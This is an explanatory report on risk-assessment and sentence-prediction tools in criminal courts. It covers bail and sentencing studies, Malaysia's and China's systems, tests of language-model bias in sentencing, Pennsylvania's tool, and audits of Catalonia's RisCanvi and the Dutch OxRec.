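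The better judges seemed to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the better judges in the study were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was a weak predictor of how those people would behave. The study included only 62 judges, about six of whom were in the better group, so their habits may not be a reliable guide for others.

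Kleinberg and colleagues found that New York judges making bail decisions also erred by giving too much weight to the current charge. The judges tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous. Using the same data, Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

The Dane County trial, where the judge did better than the tool, does not necessarily contradict Angelova and colleagues, because the studies used different courts and algorithms. A tool's recommendations depend on its cutoff as well as its predictions. The formula in Dane County recommended cash bail too readily, so a judge could improve on it just by being more lenient. A county could get much of the same benefit by moving the cutoff.

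The 90% figure does not estimate how many sentencing overrides are mistakes, because a sentencing judge may override a tool based on how blameworthy the defendant is rather than on a forecast. It does undermine the claim that judges can be trusted to notice when a prediction is wrong. When a judge departs from a score because the defendant seems more dangerous than it suggests, it is useful to check whether the judge's reason is a fact that predicts reoffending and that the tool has not already counted.

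### Scores as cover

Judges may face bad publicity or lose an election if they release someone who then commits a violent crime, but they rarely hear about it when they lock up someone harmless. A low score can make release less risky for the judge, who can cite the official tool's score to defend the decision.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tests this idea with bail decisions in Kentucky. Before June 2011, judges there received risk scores without recommendations. From that month, they also received a recommendation to be lenient, but only for defendants who scored below a cutoff. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the scale at the time classed 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Since judges already had the scores, the recommendation added no new information about the defendant.

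The recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. If judges had previously been lenient in 30 of 100 such cases, they would now be lenient in about 39 to 42. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright suggested that the recommendation gave judges "reputational cover", which made a visible mistake such as a violent rearrest less damaging to them. The data fit that explanation but don't show judges' motives, and some judges may have treated the recommendation as an instruction.

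The effect on Kentucky as a whole was much smaller. Green and Chen, summarising a study by Stevenson, report that the tool recommended release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then gradually fell back. The Intercept (2020) reported a larger early rise, of 13 percentage points in the first months. Stevenson's study found no effect on racial disparities, while the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that Kentucky's tool increased them. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools.

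Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders provides some evidence that risk scores can protect judges from criticism for lenient sentences. The tool can only raise the top of the recommended range for people with high scores, and the sentencing commission meant it to allow longer sentences. People who scored just above a cutoff received sentences 34% longer than those just below it. Yet incarceration and average sentences for sex offenders fell after the tool was introduced, because judges became more lenient towards people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political attack. Several judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. However, their sample of sex offenders was small, and they did not test this explanation directly.

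### Whether judges rely on scores too much

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence points against it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest that judges generally over-rely on risk scores. They point to the frequent overrides, the lack of any clear effect in the Dane County trial, and the declining influence of Virginia's tool. Garrett and Monahan note a similar pattern in Harris County, Texas, where judges departed from the pretrial agency's release recommendations up to 66% of the time.

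An older review suggests larger effects. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 studies of risk tools, covering decisions before trial and after conviction, and found odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. These ratios correspond to a fall in incarceration from 50% to about 39%, or in reoffending from 20% to about 17.5%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but the first would be a major change in any prison system. The estimates are doubtful because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak. Courts that adopt a risk tool often adopt other reforms at the same time, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from theirs.

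Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are right about blanket deference, which these studies rule out in the courts they cover, but narrower problems could remain. A judge who overrides a third of recommendations may still accept the ones that are wrong. Averages can also hide opposite effects, as they would have in the vignette experiment. A drop in use does not show good judgment either, since judges may stop looking at a tool whether it is right or wrong.

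Some critics fear that judges decide on a sentence first and cite the score afterwards to justify it. The Virginia data allow a partial test. If judges always did this, defendants just below the cutoff would get the same sentences as those just above it. The sentences differed, so the recommendation changed some outcomes. But the difference in incarceration was only 6 percentage points, so for most people near the cutoff the recommendation made no difference to whether they went to jail or prison. Court records cannot show whether judges in those cases ignored the tool or used it to justify what they would have done anyway. A better test would have judges write down a provisional sentence before they saw the score.

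The cover Albright describes is different because it changes the decision. So far the evidence for it concerns leniency, where a favourable score lets judges take a chance they might otherwise have avoided. A high score could have the opposite effect. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models a decision-maker who treats the recommendation as the default and is reluctant to depart from it, as a judge might be with a high-risk assessment. Virginia's nonviolent tool is a poor test of this because it ticks a box for low-risk people and labels nobody "high risk". Whitcomb's presentence report carries that label. If the judge gives him probation and he breaks into another house, a reporter can easily find and quote the score. If the judge sends him to prison, nobody will learn whether he would have reoffended on probation.

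## Systems that suggest the sentence itself

The judge who sees Whitcomb's "high" label must still decide Whitcomb's sentence. Some courts have used software that proposes the sentence itself, such as 14 months for a burglar of Whitcomb's age and record. Developers usually build these systems from the sentences that judges gave in earlier cases. Researchers have also asked large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose sentences in invented cases. Developers train those models mainly on general text.

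A state can check a risk tool's forecasts by waiting three years and counting who reoffended, but no later event can show that 14 months was the right sentence. If Whitcomb breaks into another house after his release, 14 months may still have been all he deserved, and if he never offends again, six months might have been enough. Developers can therefore only measure how closely the software matches judges' past sentences, which treats those sentences as correct.

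### What a model learns from past sentences

Suppose judges in Whitcomb's state have given Black burglars 12 months on average and white burglars with the same record 10 months. Half of the burglars come from Northside, where 80% of burglars are Black, and half from Southside, where 80% are white, so half of all burglars are Black. Developers could train three models on these sentences, each of which would recommend the average past sentence for people with the same inputs.

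| Inputs | Average recommendation, Black burglars | Average recommendation, white burglars | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and race | 12.00 months | 10.00 months | 2.00 months |
| Record and district | 11.36 months | 10.64 months | 0.72 months |
| Record only | 11.00 months | 11.00 months | None |

A model can therefore reproduce a past disparity in full, in part or not at all, depending on its inputs. But the model that uses race matches the old sentences best, so developers who choose inputs for accuracy will tend to preserve the disparity. Even the fairest of the three models closes the gap partly by adding a month to white burglars' sentences. If judges used to punish every burglar too harshly, all three models will also suggest sentences that are too harsh.

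Once judges start following the recommendations, their new sentences become training data for the next version. That version will match judges' decisions more closely, but only because judges have been copying the software.

### Malaysia's sentencing software

A magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of the Malaysian state of Sabah, first used such a system in February 2020. The judiciary had developed it with a company, Sarawak Information Systems, using the courts' electronic case records, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026). The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) reported that it covered only drug possession and rape at first. The main aim was consistency, and a month before the launch, Free Malaysia Today's *Courts go high-tech with AI to ensure consistency in sentencing* (2020) predicted that inconsistent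 sentences would "no longer be an issue".

In July 2021, the registrar of Malaysia's Federal Court announced that lower courts in Peninsular Malaysia would start using a version of the system in phases. The judge or magistrate enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the quantity of any drugs. The software recommends a sentencing range based on comparable cases from Sabah and neighbouring Sarawak, so courts on the peninsula get advice based on how judges elsewhere have sentenced. Reoffending records will eventually show if a risk tool fits badly in a new place. Comparing this system's recommendations with past sentences on the peninsula could show that judges there sentenced differently, but not which judges were right.

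The developers removed race from the inputs, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2022). Nationality and marital status are harder to justify in a sentence predictor than in a risk tool, where developers can at least argue that they help predict reoffending. In a sentence predictor, the weight on marital status only reflects how much more leniently or harshly judges have treated married people. GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* also lists gender and "past acquittals" as inputs. Counting acquittals would mean weighing charges on which a court had cleared the person, but GovInsider may have misdescribed the criminal record that the Blavatnik School lists.

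The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, analysed pilot cases and found that judges followed the software's recommendation in only a third of them. Some judges gave a lighter sentence than it suggested because of mitigating circumstances. The one-third figure does not show how far judges departed from the recommendation in the other cases, and a difference of a month matters much less than a difference of a year. The institute also thought that five years of training data, from 2014 to 2019, was rather little.

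Abang Iskandar, then the chief judge of Sabah and Sarawak, told GovInsider that the system saved time and that judges were free to depart from its recommendations because the inputs may leave out what is unique to a case. His defence is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that the system makes sentencing more consistent. If judges set the advice aside in two cases out of three, the software can make sentences more alike only if those departures reflect real differences between cases. Testing that would require judges' reasons, which are sometimes missing. The Blavatnik School describes a case in which the trial court gave a longer sentence than the software recommended, and an appeal court then shortened it without explanation.

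Defence lawyers objected from the start. The Star's *Coded justice* (2020) reports that one argued on the day of the first hearing that the software violated the Federal Constitution. Another, Hamid Ismail, was taken aback when a court in Sabah used the software to sentence his client, according to *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022). By July 2026, Malaysia still had no mandatory AI training for judges and no rules specifically on AI in criminal cases.

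### China's similar-case systems

Chinese courts rely more on showing judges how other courts decided similar cases. In 2020, the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, began requiring judges to search for similar cases in some situations, such as when the law is unclear. If the search turns up one of the court's official "guiding cases", the judge must normally take it into account. Other similar cases are only for reference. Some local courts have added software that suggests a sentence or warns a judge whose draft departs from the usual pattern.

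In December 2022, the same court issued an opinion on AI that allows software to assist judges but never to replace them, however advanced it becomes. Judges may decline to use it, and they remain responsible for the decision. But the opinion also allows courts to refer to AI results when they supervise judges' work. A judge who ignores a warning may therefore have to explain the sentence to a superior, which could make the advice hard to refuse even though it is officially optional. There is little public evidence on what Chinese judges do with the suggestions, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

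### A predictor that public defenders hardly used

A defence lawyer can use the same kind of model to forecast what a judge will do. The lawyer can check this forecast against the sentence the judge eventually passes. If Whitcomb's lawyer knew that similar burglars usually got 14 months, the lawyer could tell him that an 18-month plea offer was a bad one.

In 2016, the law professor David Abrams was looking for a public defender's office to test such software. He suggested in an email that it could help inexperienced lawyers and reassure sceptical clients that they were getting a good deal. He planned to choose at random which lawyers received it first. *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016), a post on the legal blog Simple Justice, published the email and objected to testing a professor's tool on real, poor defendants.

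*Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) reports the field experiment that followed. The researchers, including Megan Stevenson, who also worked on the Virginia study, gave public defenders new software that predicted sentences. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and tests showed that the software predicted sentences better than they did, but they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

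Interviews and a prediction quiz helped explain why. Many lawyers doubted that the benefit would be worth the effort of changing an established routine. Some distrusted software that lacked facts they knew about the case, even though its predictions were better than their intuition. Ethical questions about the design also reduced trust.

The use of race shows how hard those design questions can be. In the burglary example, a model that leaves out race would predict 11 months for a Black client who could expect 12, so the lawyer might turn down a good offer. Including race would correct the forecast, but the lawyer might then advise a Black client to accept a longer sentence than they would advise a white client to accept.

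The lawyers' distrust had some basis. A model can be more accurate on average and still be wrong about a client whose victim plans to ask the judge for mercy. A lawyer could start from the forecast and adjust it for such facts, but the bail studies found that most judges adjusted badly. The experiment shows that early interest in a tool is poor evidence that lawyers will use it. It cannot show whether clients would have received shorter sentences if their lawyers had used the software.

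### Tests of language models

A sentence predictor like Malaysia's uses a fixed list of inputs, so developers can at least leave race out. A language model reads whatever text it receives, and the wording may reveal a person's race. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) tested the effect of dialect on several models, including versions of GPT. The prompts contained statements in either African American English or standard American English and never mentioned the speaker's race.

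In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on such a statement. They convicted 69% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62% when it was in standard English. In another experiment, the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the models chose between life imprisonment and death. They chose death 28% of the time for speakers of African American English and 23% for speakers of standard English.

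A real case file contains more than one statement, and the extra facts might reduce the effect of dialect. But presentence reports often quote the defendant, and deleting race from the file would leave those quotations in. Hofmann and colleagues also found that training models on human feedback, a common way of making them less offensive, did not remove the prejudice about dialect. A model could therefore give inoffensive answers to direct questions about race and still treat Black defendants more harshly.

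*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o decides cases as judges do. Posner and Saran gave the model a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with human subjects, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. The same was true of law students, while professional judges showed the opposite pattern. Different prompts failed to make the model respond more like the judges.

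A judge deciding an appeal on a point of law may be right to follow precedent and ignore sympathy. Sympathy has a more legitimate role in sentencing, where a hard childhood or sincere remorse can count as mitigation. A model that ignored such facts would treat defendants alike only by leaving out things the law allows a judge to consider. The experiment did not ask GPT-4o for a sentence, so it cannot show that the model would have ignored them. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran conclude that AI should support judges and not try to replicate them. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner still thought that models were unlikely to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

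In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked five models for a prison term for someone who had stolen from patients. The two versions of the case differed only in whether the thief was a receptionist or a doctor. Liu ran each version until a model had given ten usable answers and then averaged them, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers.

| Model | Receptionist | Doctor |
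|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 3.05 years | 3.21 years |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 3.40 years | 3.35 years |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.08 years | 3.14 years |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.94 years | 3.67 years |

Human subjects in one study gave the higher-status defendant about eight months more. Three of the models showed smaller differences, which could be chance with only ten answers each, but DeepSeek gave the doctor about a year more. The choice of model affected the sentence more than the defendant's job did. Gemini gave the receptionist almost two years more than DeepSeek did.

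Another case concerned an expert who testified that a defendant was mentally fit to stand trial. Liu asked the models to rate how likely a death sentence was on a scale from 1 to 10. Changing the expert's university from Yale to Ohio State raised the average rating by 0.1 to 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 points in a study of human jurors. No model's average was above 4.3, but individual answers went as high as 9.

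Liu also tested for the "virtuous victim effect", people's tendency to think better of someone's character because another person has harmed them. The models rated a student's character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, compared with 0.5 points for people. People also tend to think less of a sexual assault victim who first consented to intimacy and then asked the attacker to stop. The models did not rate such a victim lower, but the evidence for this is limited. Only the two ChatGPT models rated victims both with and without the earlier consent, and they gave both the maximum of 9, which left little room for a difference to appear. None of these questions involved choosing a sentence, so Liu did not test whether a model that rates victims more highly might also punish offenders more harshly.

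Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the figures do not show how biased current models are. A court that wanted to use a current model would have to run similar tests itself, on realistic case files, and repeat them whenever the developer changed the model. Otherwise two people could get different suggested sentences for the same crime because the developer had updated the software between their hearings.

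### Consistency between judges

The best argument for these systems is that sentences should not depend on which judge hears the case. In the Harris County bail hearings that Manchanda and colleagues studied, two magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. One magistrate might release Whitcomb, who is 24, while the other required cash bail. Sentencing judges consider more than bail magistrates do, so their rate of disagreement may be different. But software that told judges what their colleagues usually do could at least make them aware of such differences.

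Whether it would reduce them depends partly on the software. A points table gives the same answer every time. In a civil discrimination case that Liu also used, Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. A court could make a language model more consistent by averaging many answers, but the average would still depend on which model the court had bought. *Beyond black boxes and biases*, an article on inconsistency in sentencing, notes that an AI system may weigh every element of a sentence at once, so a defendant cannot easily tell which one to challenge. If the past sentences were too harsh or discriminatory, judges who followed the software would consistently repeat the mistake.

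A more modest proposal is to let judges decide first and use software to flag unusual sentences. Liu suggests that such a flag might prompt a judge to reconsider. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several partners, including two universities, have built a version for the defence. According to Government Technology's *Criminal justice algorithm predicts risk of biased sentencing*, one model estimates the usual sentence from facts such as the offence and criminal history, and a second predicts which defendants are likely to receive an unusually harsh one.

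In their Harris County study, Manchanda and colleagues looked for bail decisions that none of the good simple models of a magistrate's behaviour could reproduce. These made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions and found that every one involved a mistake in the data, charges from outside the county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. Flagging such decisions would therefore have been a poor way to detect bias in that sample, though it could have helped the county find and correct bad records.

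Such a check would also miss a magistrate who was harsh in every case, because each decision would fit that magistrate's own pattern. Detecting this requires comparing the magistrate with others who hear similar cases. A consistent bias against one group is just as hard to see in a single case, since it may add only a month or two to each sentence.

Comparing many past sentences can reveal racial disparities without recommending a sentence. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use statistics to challenge such disparities in charging and sentencing. Komarla (2026), in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*, describes a free tool that makes these comparisons using 95,000 state prison records. If 60 of 200 Black people convicted of robbery in a county had received extra time for using a gun, compared with 40 of 200 white people with similar records, the tool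 would report that the Black group was 1.5 times as likely to get it. Ordinary software does the calculation, and a language model, GPT-5-mini, only writes up the results. Komarla separated the tasks because general-purpose models often make statistical mistakes.

Human graders scored 30 of these write-ups on a scale from 0 to 1. The model averaged 0.80 for explaining margins of error but only 0.61 for handling sample size, so a lawyer would need to check each write-up before filing it. The records also cover only people who went to prison. If judges gave white robbers probation more often, those robbers would be missing from the comparison and the tool could understate the disparity. A state committee found only three cases in which a trial court had held a hearing on such statistics and ruled on the merits. The courts rejected two of the claims, criticising the experts' methods and the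 lack of examples of people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct.

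## Limits on the use of scores and checks on the tools

A state that gives its judges risk scores can limit which decisions the scores may affect. A mistaken "high" score does far more harm if a judge can add years to a sentence because of it than if it only leads a probation officer to write a longer report.

### What a score may change

| What the score may do | Example | Likely effect of a score that is too high |
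|---|---|---|
| Divert people from prison | Virginia's tool for drug and property crimes | The person misses a chance to avoid prison |
| Lengthen the sentence | Virginia's tool for sex offenders | The person may serve more time |
| Prompt a fuller report | Pennsylvania's tool | The court waits for more information |
| Set supervision and treatment | Arizona's tool | The person gets stricter conditions than necessary |

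Even using a risk score only to set how often someone must see a probation officer can lead to prison. Someone who reports weekly has over four times as many appointments to miss as someone who reports monthly, and a court may revoke probation for missed appointments.

Virginia's tool could only divert people, so nobody should have done worse than under the ordinary guidelines, but sentences for people with high scores still became longer. A legislature could also produce this result on purpose. Suppose burglars usually get 18 months, and a new law sets the standard term at 24 months, with six months off for low risk. The score can only shorten the new standard term, yet everyone without a low score serves six months more than before. A fair comparison uses the sentences people got before the tool was introduced.

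Limits on a score's use can also fail when people other than its intended users see it. Catalonia's prison tool, RisCanvi, is meant to inform staff, who may change its rating if they give reasons. Singh and Castillo cite press reports of prosecutors opposing prisoners' release by quoting high scores that staff had already lowered. The same could happen at sentencing with a score meant for planning treatment, because the prosecutor also reads the presentence report. The surest protection is to calculate such a score after sentencing, as some probation departments do.

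### The objection to punishing a predicted act

Many critics hold that courts may punish people only for what they have done. If a high score raises a burglar's sentence from two years to three, the burglary is the same, so the third year seems to punish crimes that the burglar has not committed and may never commit. The burglar cannot deny the accusation, because there is no act to deny. Making the tool more accurate would not resolve this objection, though errors make the practice harder to defend.

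Of 100 people rated "high" in Whitcomb's state, 60 would reoffend within three years. If 60% of those 60 did so in the first year, as among people leaving federal prison, holding all 100 for an extra year would stop 36 from reoffending during that year. The other 64 would spend the year in prison even though they would not have reoffended in that time, and some of the 36 might still reoffend after their release.

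Limiting retributivists can reply that, as long as three years is within the range of "not undeserved" terms, the third year punishes the burglary itself, and a low-risk burglar merely gets a shorter sentence.

Critics can answer that two equally guilty burglars still serve different terms, and only a forecast explains the difference. The dispute is then about whether someone who gets no more than he deserves can complain that an equally guilty person got less. Courts already accept some inequality of this kind, such as when they shorten the sentence of a defendant who is dying or has helped the police. But those reasons concern the defendant's suffering or conduct, while a risk score may depend on age or unemployment.

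The reply also becomes weaker as the sentencing range gets wider. With a range of one to three years, the forecast can affect two years of a person's sentence. If a legislature allowed one to twenty years for burglary and treated any sentence in that range as deserved, the forecast could affect nineteen years.

The Model Penal Code favours using risk scores to reduce sentences, even where the law would otherwise make prison mandatory, but it does not ban longer sentences for people with high scores. Using scores only for leniency avoids the main objection, that a score could push a sentence above what the person deserves. Equally guilty people could still receive different sentences, however. Courts do not have to follow the Code unless a legislature adopts it.

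### Pennsylvania's tool

Pennsylvania spent ten years deciding what to use its risk score for. A 2010 law required the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to adopt a risk assessment tool for sentencing, according to the commission's *Risk Assessment*. The law allowed courts to use the tool to estimate a person's risk, decide whether they needed a fuller assessment or a presentence report, and help identify candidates for alternative sentences. The commission built the tool from the records of 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, whom it followed for three years, according to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology*.

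The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing published its first proposal in April 2015 and had reached its fifth by July 2019. Under the April 2018 version, judges would have had to consider a summary of the risk assessment in many felony cases. The commission stressed that the tool did not recommend a sentence. If the tool rated someone high or low risk, the commission would advise the judge to seek more information.

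The AI Now Institute, a research group, and a centre at New York University's law school still opposed the tool, and sent in comments twice in 2018 and again in 2019. The third set, the AI Now Institute's *Revisions to the Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), described the fuller assessment as part of the commission's attempt to answer doubts about whether a risk tool had any value at sentencing. The commission had also studied the effect of removing age, gender and county from the tool, and Carnegie Mellon University had reviewed it. The fifth version, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), replaced the risk labels with a note to the judge recommending a fuller report.

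By then some people wanted no tool at all. *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019), by the public broadcaster WITF, reported one critic's view that the legislature should repeal its order and the commission vice-chair's complaint that "you keep relitigating the same issues". In September 2019, two legislators on the commission voted against the tool and promised to seek repeal, according to a statement from Senator Sharif Street (2019). The order was still in the state's laws in January 2025, according to FindLaw.

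The tool has been in effect since 1 July 2020, after six months of training for judges and lawyers. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* require courts to use it to identify cases in which they should have more information. A wrong score has less direct influence on a sentence under this use than under the other three. But the fuller report may contain a more detailed risk assessment, so the judge can still see a forecast. The judge may also guess what the note means. It appears for both high-risk and low-risk people, but a judge will probably assume high risk if the defendant has ten earlier convictions.

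The data were already old when the tool took effect, because the courts had sentenced everyone in the sample at least 13 years earlier. The commission has since published a revalidation study, listed in its *Reports and Publications*.

### Local validation

Limiting how a score is used does not make it accurate, so an agency needs to test a tool on local people like those it will score before adopting it, and repeat the test later. RisCanvi, which Catalonia uses for decisions about prison conditions and parole, is an example of what such a test can reveal. Its error rates do not apply to sentencing, but a court could run the same checks.

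RisCanvi uses 43 facts about each prisoner. Twenty are fixed, such as the age when the person began offending, and 23 can change, such as education. Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as the developers had used to train the current version. They compared RisCanvi with new models on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Of these people, 29% returned to prison for a new crime within five years.

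The new models included points tables and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The table shows the published error rates as numbers of people per 1,000 released, of whom 290 reoffended and 710 did not.

| Model | Reoffenders labelled high risk | Reoffenders missed | Non-reoffenders labelled high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 46 | 244 | 37 |
| Boosted trees | 255 | 35 | 331 |
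| One points table | 241 | 49 | 305 |
| Lowest score from 78 points tables | 200 | 90 | 197 |

RisCanvi missed 84% of reoffenders. It still classified 71.5% of people correctly, because most people did not reoffend. Labelling everyone low risk would have been correct for about 71% of them.

The method in the last row has the best balance of the two kinds of error, but it labels 28% of non-reoffenders high risk, compared with 5% for RisCanvi. For every 1,000 people released, replacing RisCanvi with this method would identify about 154 more reoffenders and wrongly label about 160 more people as high risk. Many prisons would accept that exchange if the label led to a place on a training course, but it would be much harder to justify if people lost parole because of it.

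Some of the difference between RisCanvi and the new models may come from the cutoff, because RisCanvi classifies very few people as high risk. Singh and Castillo compared the models using measures that depend on the cutoff. An AUC for each model would have shown more clearly how much better the new ones are at ranking people by risk.

### Results by group

An overall test can hide a tool's failure for a small group, as the Canadian case of Jeffrey Ewert showed. Singh and Castillo therefore compared error rates by age, sex and nationality. Among people released in 2019, RisCanvi's false negative rates differed by up to 15 percentage points between groups, and its false positive rates by up to 7.5 points. With the lowest score from the 78 tables, the largest gaps were 5.9 points for false negatives and 0.5 points for false positives.

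The researchers reduced the gaps without giving each group its own cutoff. They first found the most accurate points table they could, then searched among tables that were nearly as accurate for those with the smallest differences between groups. They also required that no sign of progress, such as more education, could raise a person's score.

The gap of 0.5 points is probably partly luck, because the same method had a gap of 14.2 points in the data used to build the tables. Women made up under 4% of all releases, which suggests that the 2019 test included only about 70 women. If 20 of them reoffended, one more mistake would change their false negative rate by five points. An agency with so few women in its data would have to combine several years of releases before it could say much about them.

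### When equally good models disagree

The 78 points tables had similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups, so Catalonia could have defended choosing any of them. But a prisoner might be high risk under one table and low risk under another. Singh and Castillo found that two tables picked at random gave the same person the same label 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on the label for nearly 70% of people, and most disagreements involved people close to the cutoff.

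Similar accuracy does not guarantee this much agreement. Suppose ten models are each right about 70% of people. If they all make the same mistakes, they always agree. But their mistakes could also be spread so evenly that exactly three of the ten are wrong about each person. Ten models form 45 pairs, and the three wrong models would disagree with the seven right ones in 3 × 7 = 21 of them. Any two models would then agree about only 24 of every 45 people, or 53%.

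The 91% figure therefore means that the tables mostly made the same mistakes, not that they were right 91% of the time. A single points table was wrong about 35% of the people released in 2019. The figure also covers only one source of disagreement, because all 78 tables used the same facts to predict the same outcome over the same five years. Developers who chose a different outcome or follow-up period, as Greene and colleagues imagined, might disagree much more. Earlier studies of the COMPAS data often found more disagreement between models, and Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements on fairness and progress ruled out many of the models that would have disagreed.

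For the remaining disagreements, they propose giving each person the lowest score that any table produces. Someone is then rated high risk only if all 78 tables give that rating. The proposal follows the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. It also helps prisoners who cannot see the formula and so cannot find out that an equally good one would have rated them lower.

The rule misses more reoffenders than a single points table (90 versus 49 in every 1,000 people released). Part of its success may also come from the extra reoffenders in the training data, which probably made every table predict too much reoffending. Taking the lowest score, as the rule does, offsets that error, but a higher cutoff might also have offset some of it.

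A sentencing court could adopt the rule for scores that might lead to a harsher sentence. It would then classify Whitcomb as "high" risk only if every defensible version of the tool produced that rating. The rule would suit treatment decisions less well, because a low score could keep someone off a programme they needed. The study also did not test whether staff make better decisions with these scores, which would require a trial with the people who use them.

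### Independent audits

RisCanvi had been in use for 15 years when an audit by the firm Dribia appeared in 2024. According to Singh and Castillo's summary, the audit found a high false negative rate and significant differences in false positive rates between Spanish nationals and foreigners. It recommended replacing RisCanvi with boosted trees. The later study confirmed that RisCanvi missed most reoffenders but gave little support for switching to boosted trees. The trees scored 70.7% and a points table 70.0%, where each score is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders labelled correctly. Catalonia would therefore gain almost no accuracy by choosing the trees, which are harder to follow.

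An audit of the Dutch version of OxRec found more basic faults. The Dutch probation service used the tool about 43,500 times a year when advising prosecutors, courts and prisons, so a wrong score could reach a judge before sentencing. The service had commissioned a validation before adopting the tool in 2018. Seven years later, the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the software itself. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), concluded that the service had never used OxRec correctly.

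The programmers had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for everyone else, so prisoners' scores were too low and other people's were too high. The software also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. The service had dropped two factors, migration background and severe mental illness, without re-estimating the other weights. The software treated everyone as if they had no severe mental illness, so it understated the risk for people who had one.

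The inspectorate ran all possible combinations of answers through the tool, with and without these faults. For general reoffending, the faults changed the risk category for about 21% of combinations, making it too low for 14% and too high for 7%. For violent reoffending, they changed the category for about 6%. The share of real defendants with a wrong category could be higher or lower, because some combinations of answers are much more common than others.

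Publishing OxRec's formula did not prevent any of this. Validation had tested the formula, but the service had too few software tests to notice that its own program did not follow it. Working out a handful of scores by hand could have revealed the swap in 2018. A defence lawyer could also have found it by recalculating a client's score from the published weights.

The validation had given reasons for caution. OxRec's weights came from data on Swedish prisoners between 2001 and 2009, and the AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands. The developers lowered everyone's predicted risk to fit the Dutch data but kept the Swedish weights. Eleven of the thirteen inputs also had new definitions. In Sweden, for instance, "employed" had meant paid work, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children.

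The inspectorate also objected to two inputs, income and a neighbourhood score, as likely stand-ins for ethnicity. The probation service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed predictions by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average, which also suggests that the tool hardly needs it. Under the Dutch human rights institute's standards, an agency may use such an input only if it substantially improves the tool, among other strict conditions.

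### Monitoring and withdrawal

Nobody knows how many sentences the faults in OxRec affected. Officers' final judgments matched the tool's category in 78% of cases, and a training podcast told them their own judgment was no more reliable than a coin toss. But many officers would have reached the same view without a score. The Dutch government's response, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), says it is impossible to establish afterwards whether officers would have given different advice.

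An agency can make a later investigation easier by storing each person's answers, their score and the version of the software used. If the tool proved faulty, the agency could rerun the corrected version and tell the people whose category had changed, even if it could not show what an officer or judge would have done with the correct score.

The inspectorate warned the probation service in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026 because it had to prepare to stop safely. During the pause, officers still assess risk with a structured questionnaire, and measures such as a second officer's review replace the check against OxRec. The service plans to bring the tool back once it completes all the repairs, and the ministry expected to update parliament in autumn 2026. Three tools for male sex offenders remained in use, although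 the service had no evidence that anyone had validated two of them on Dutch offenders.

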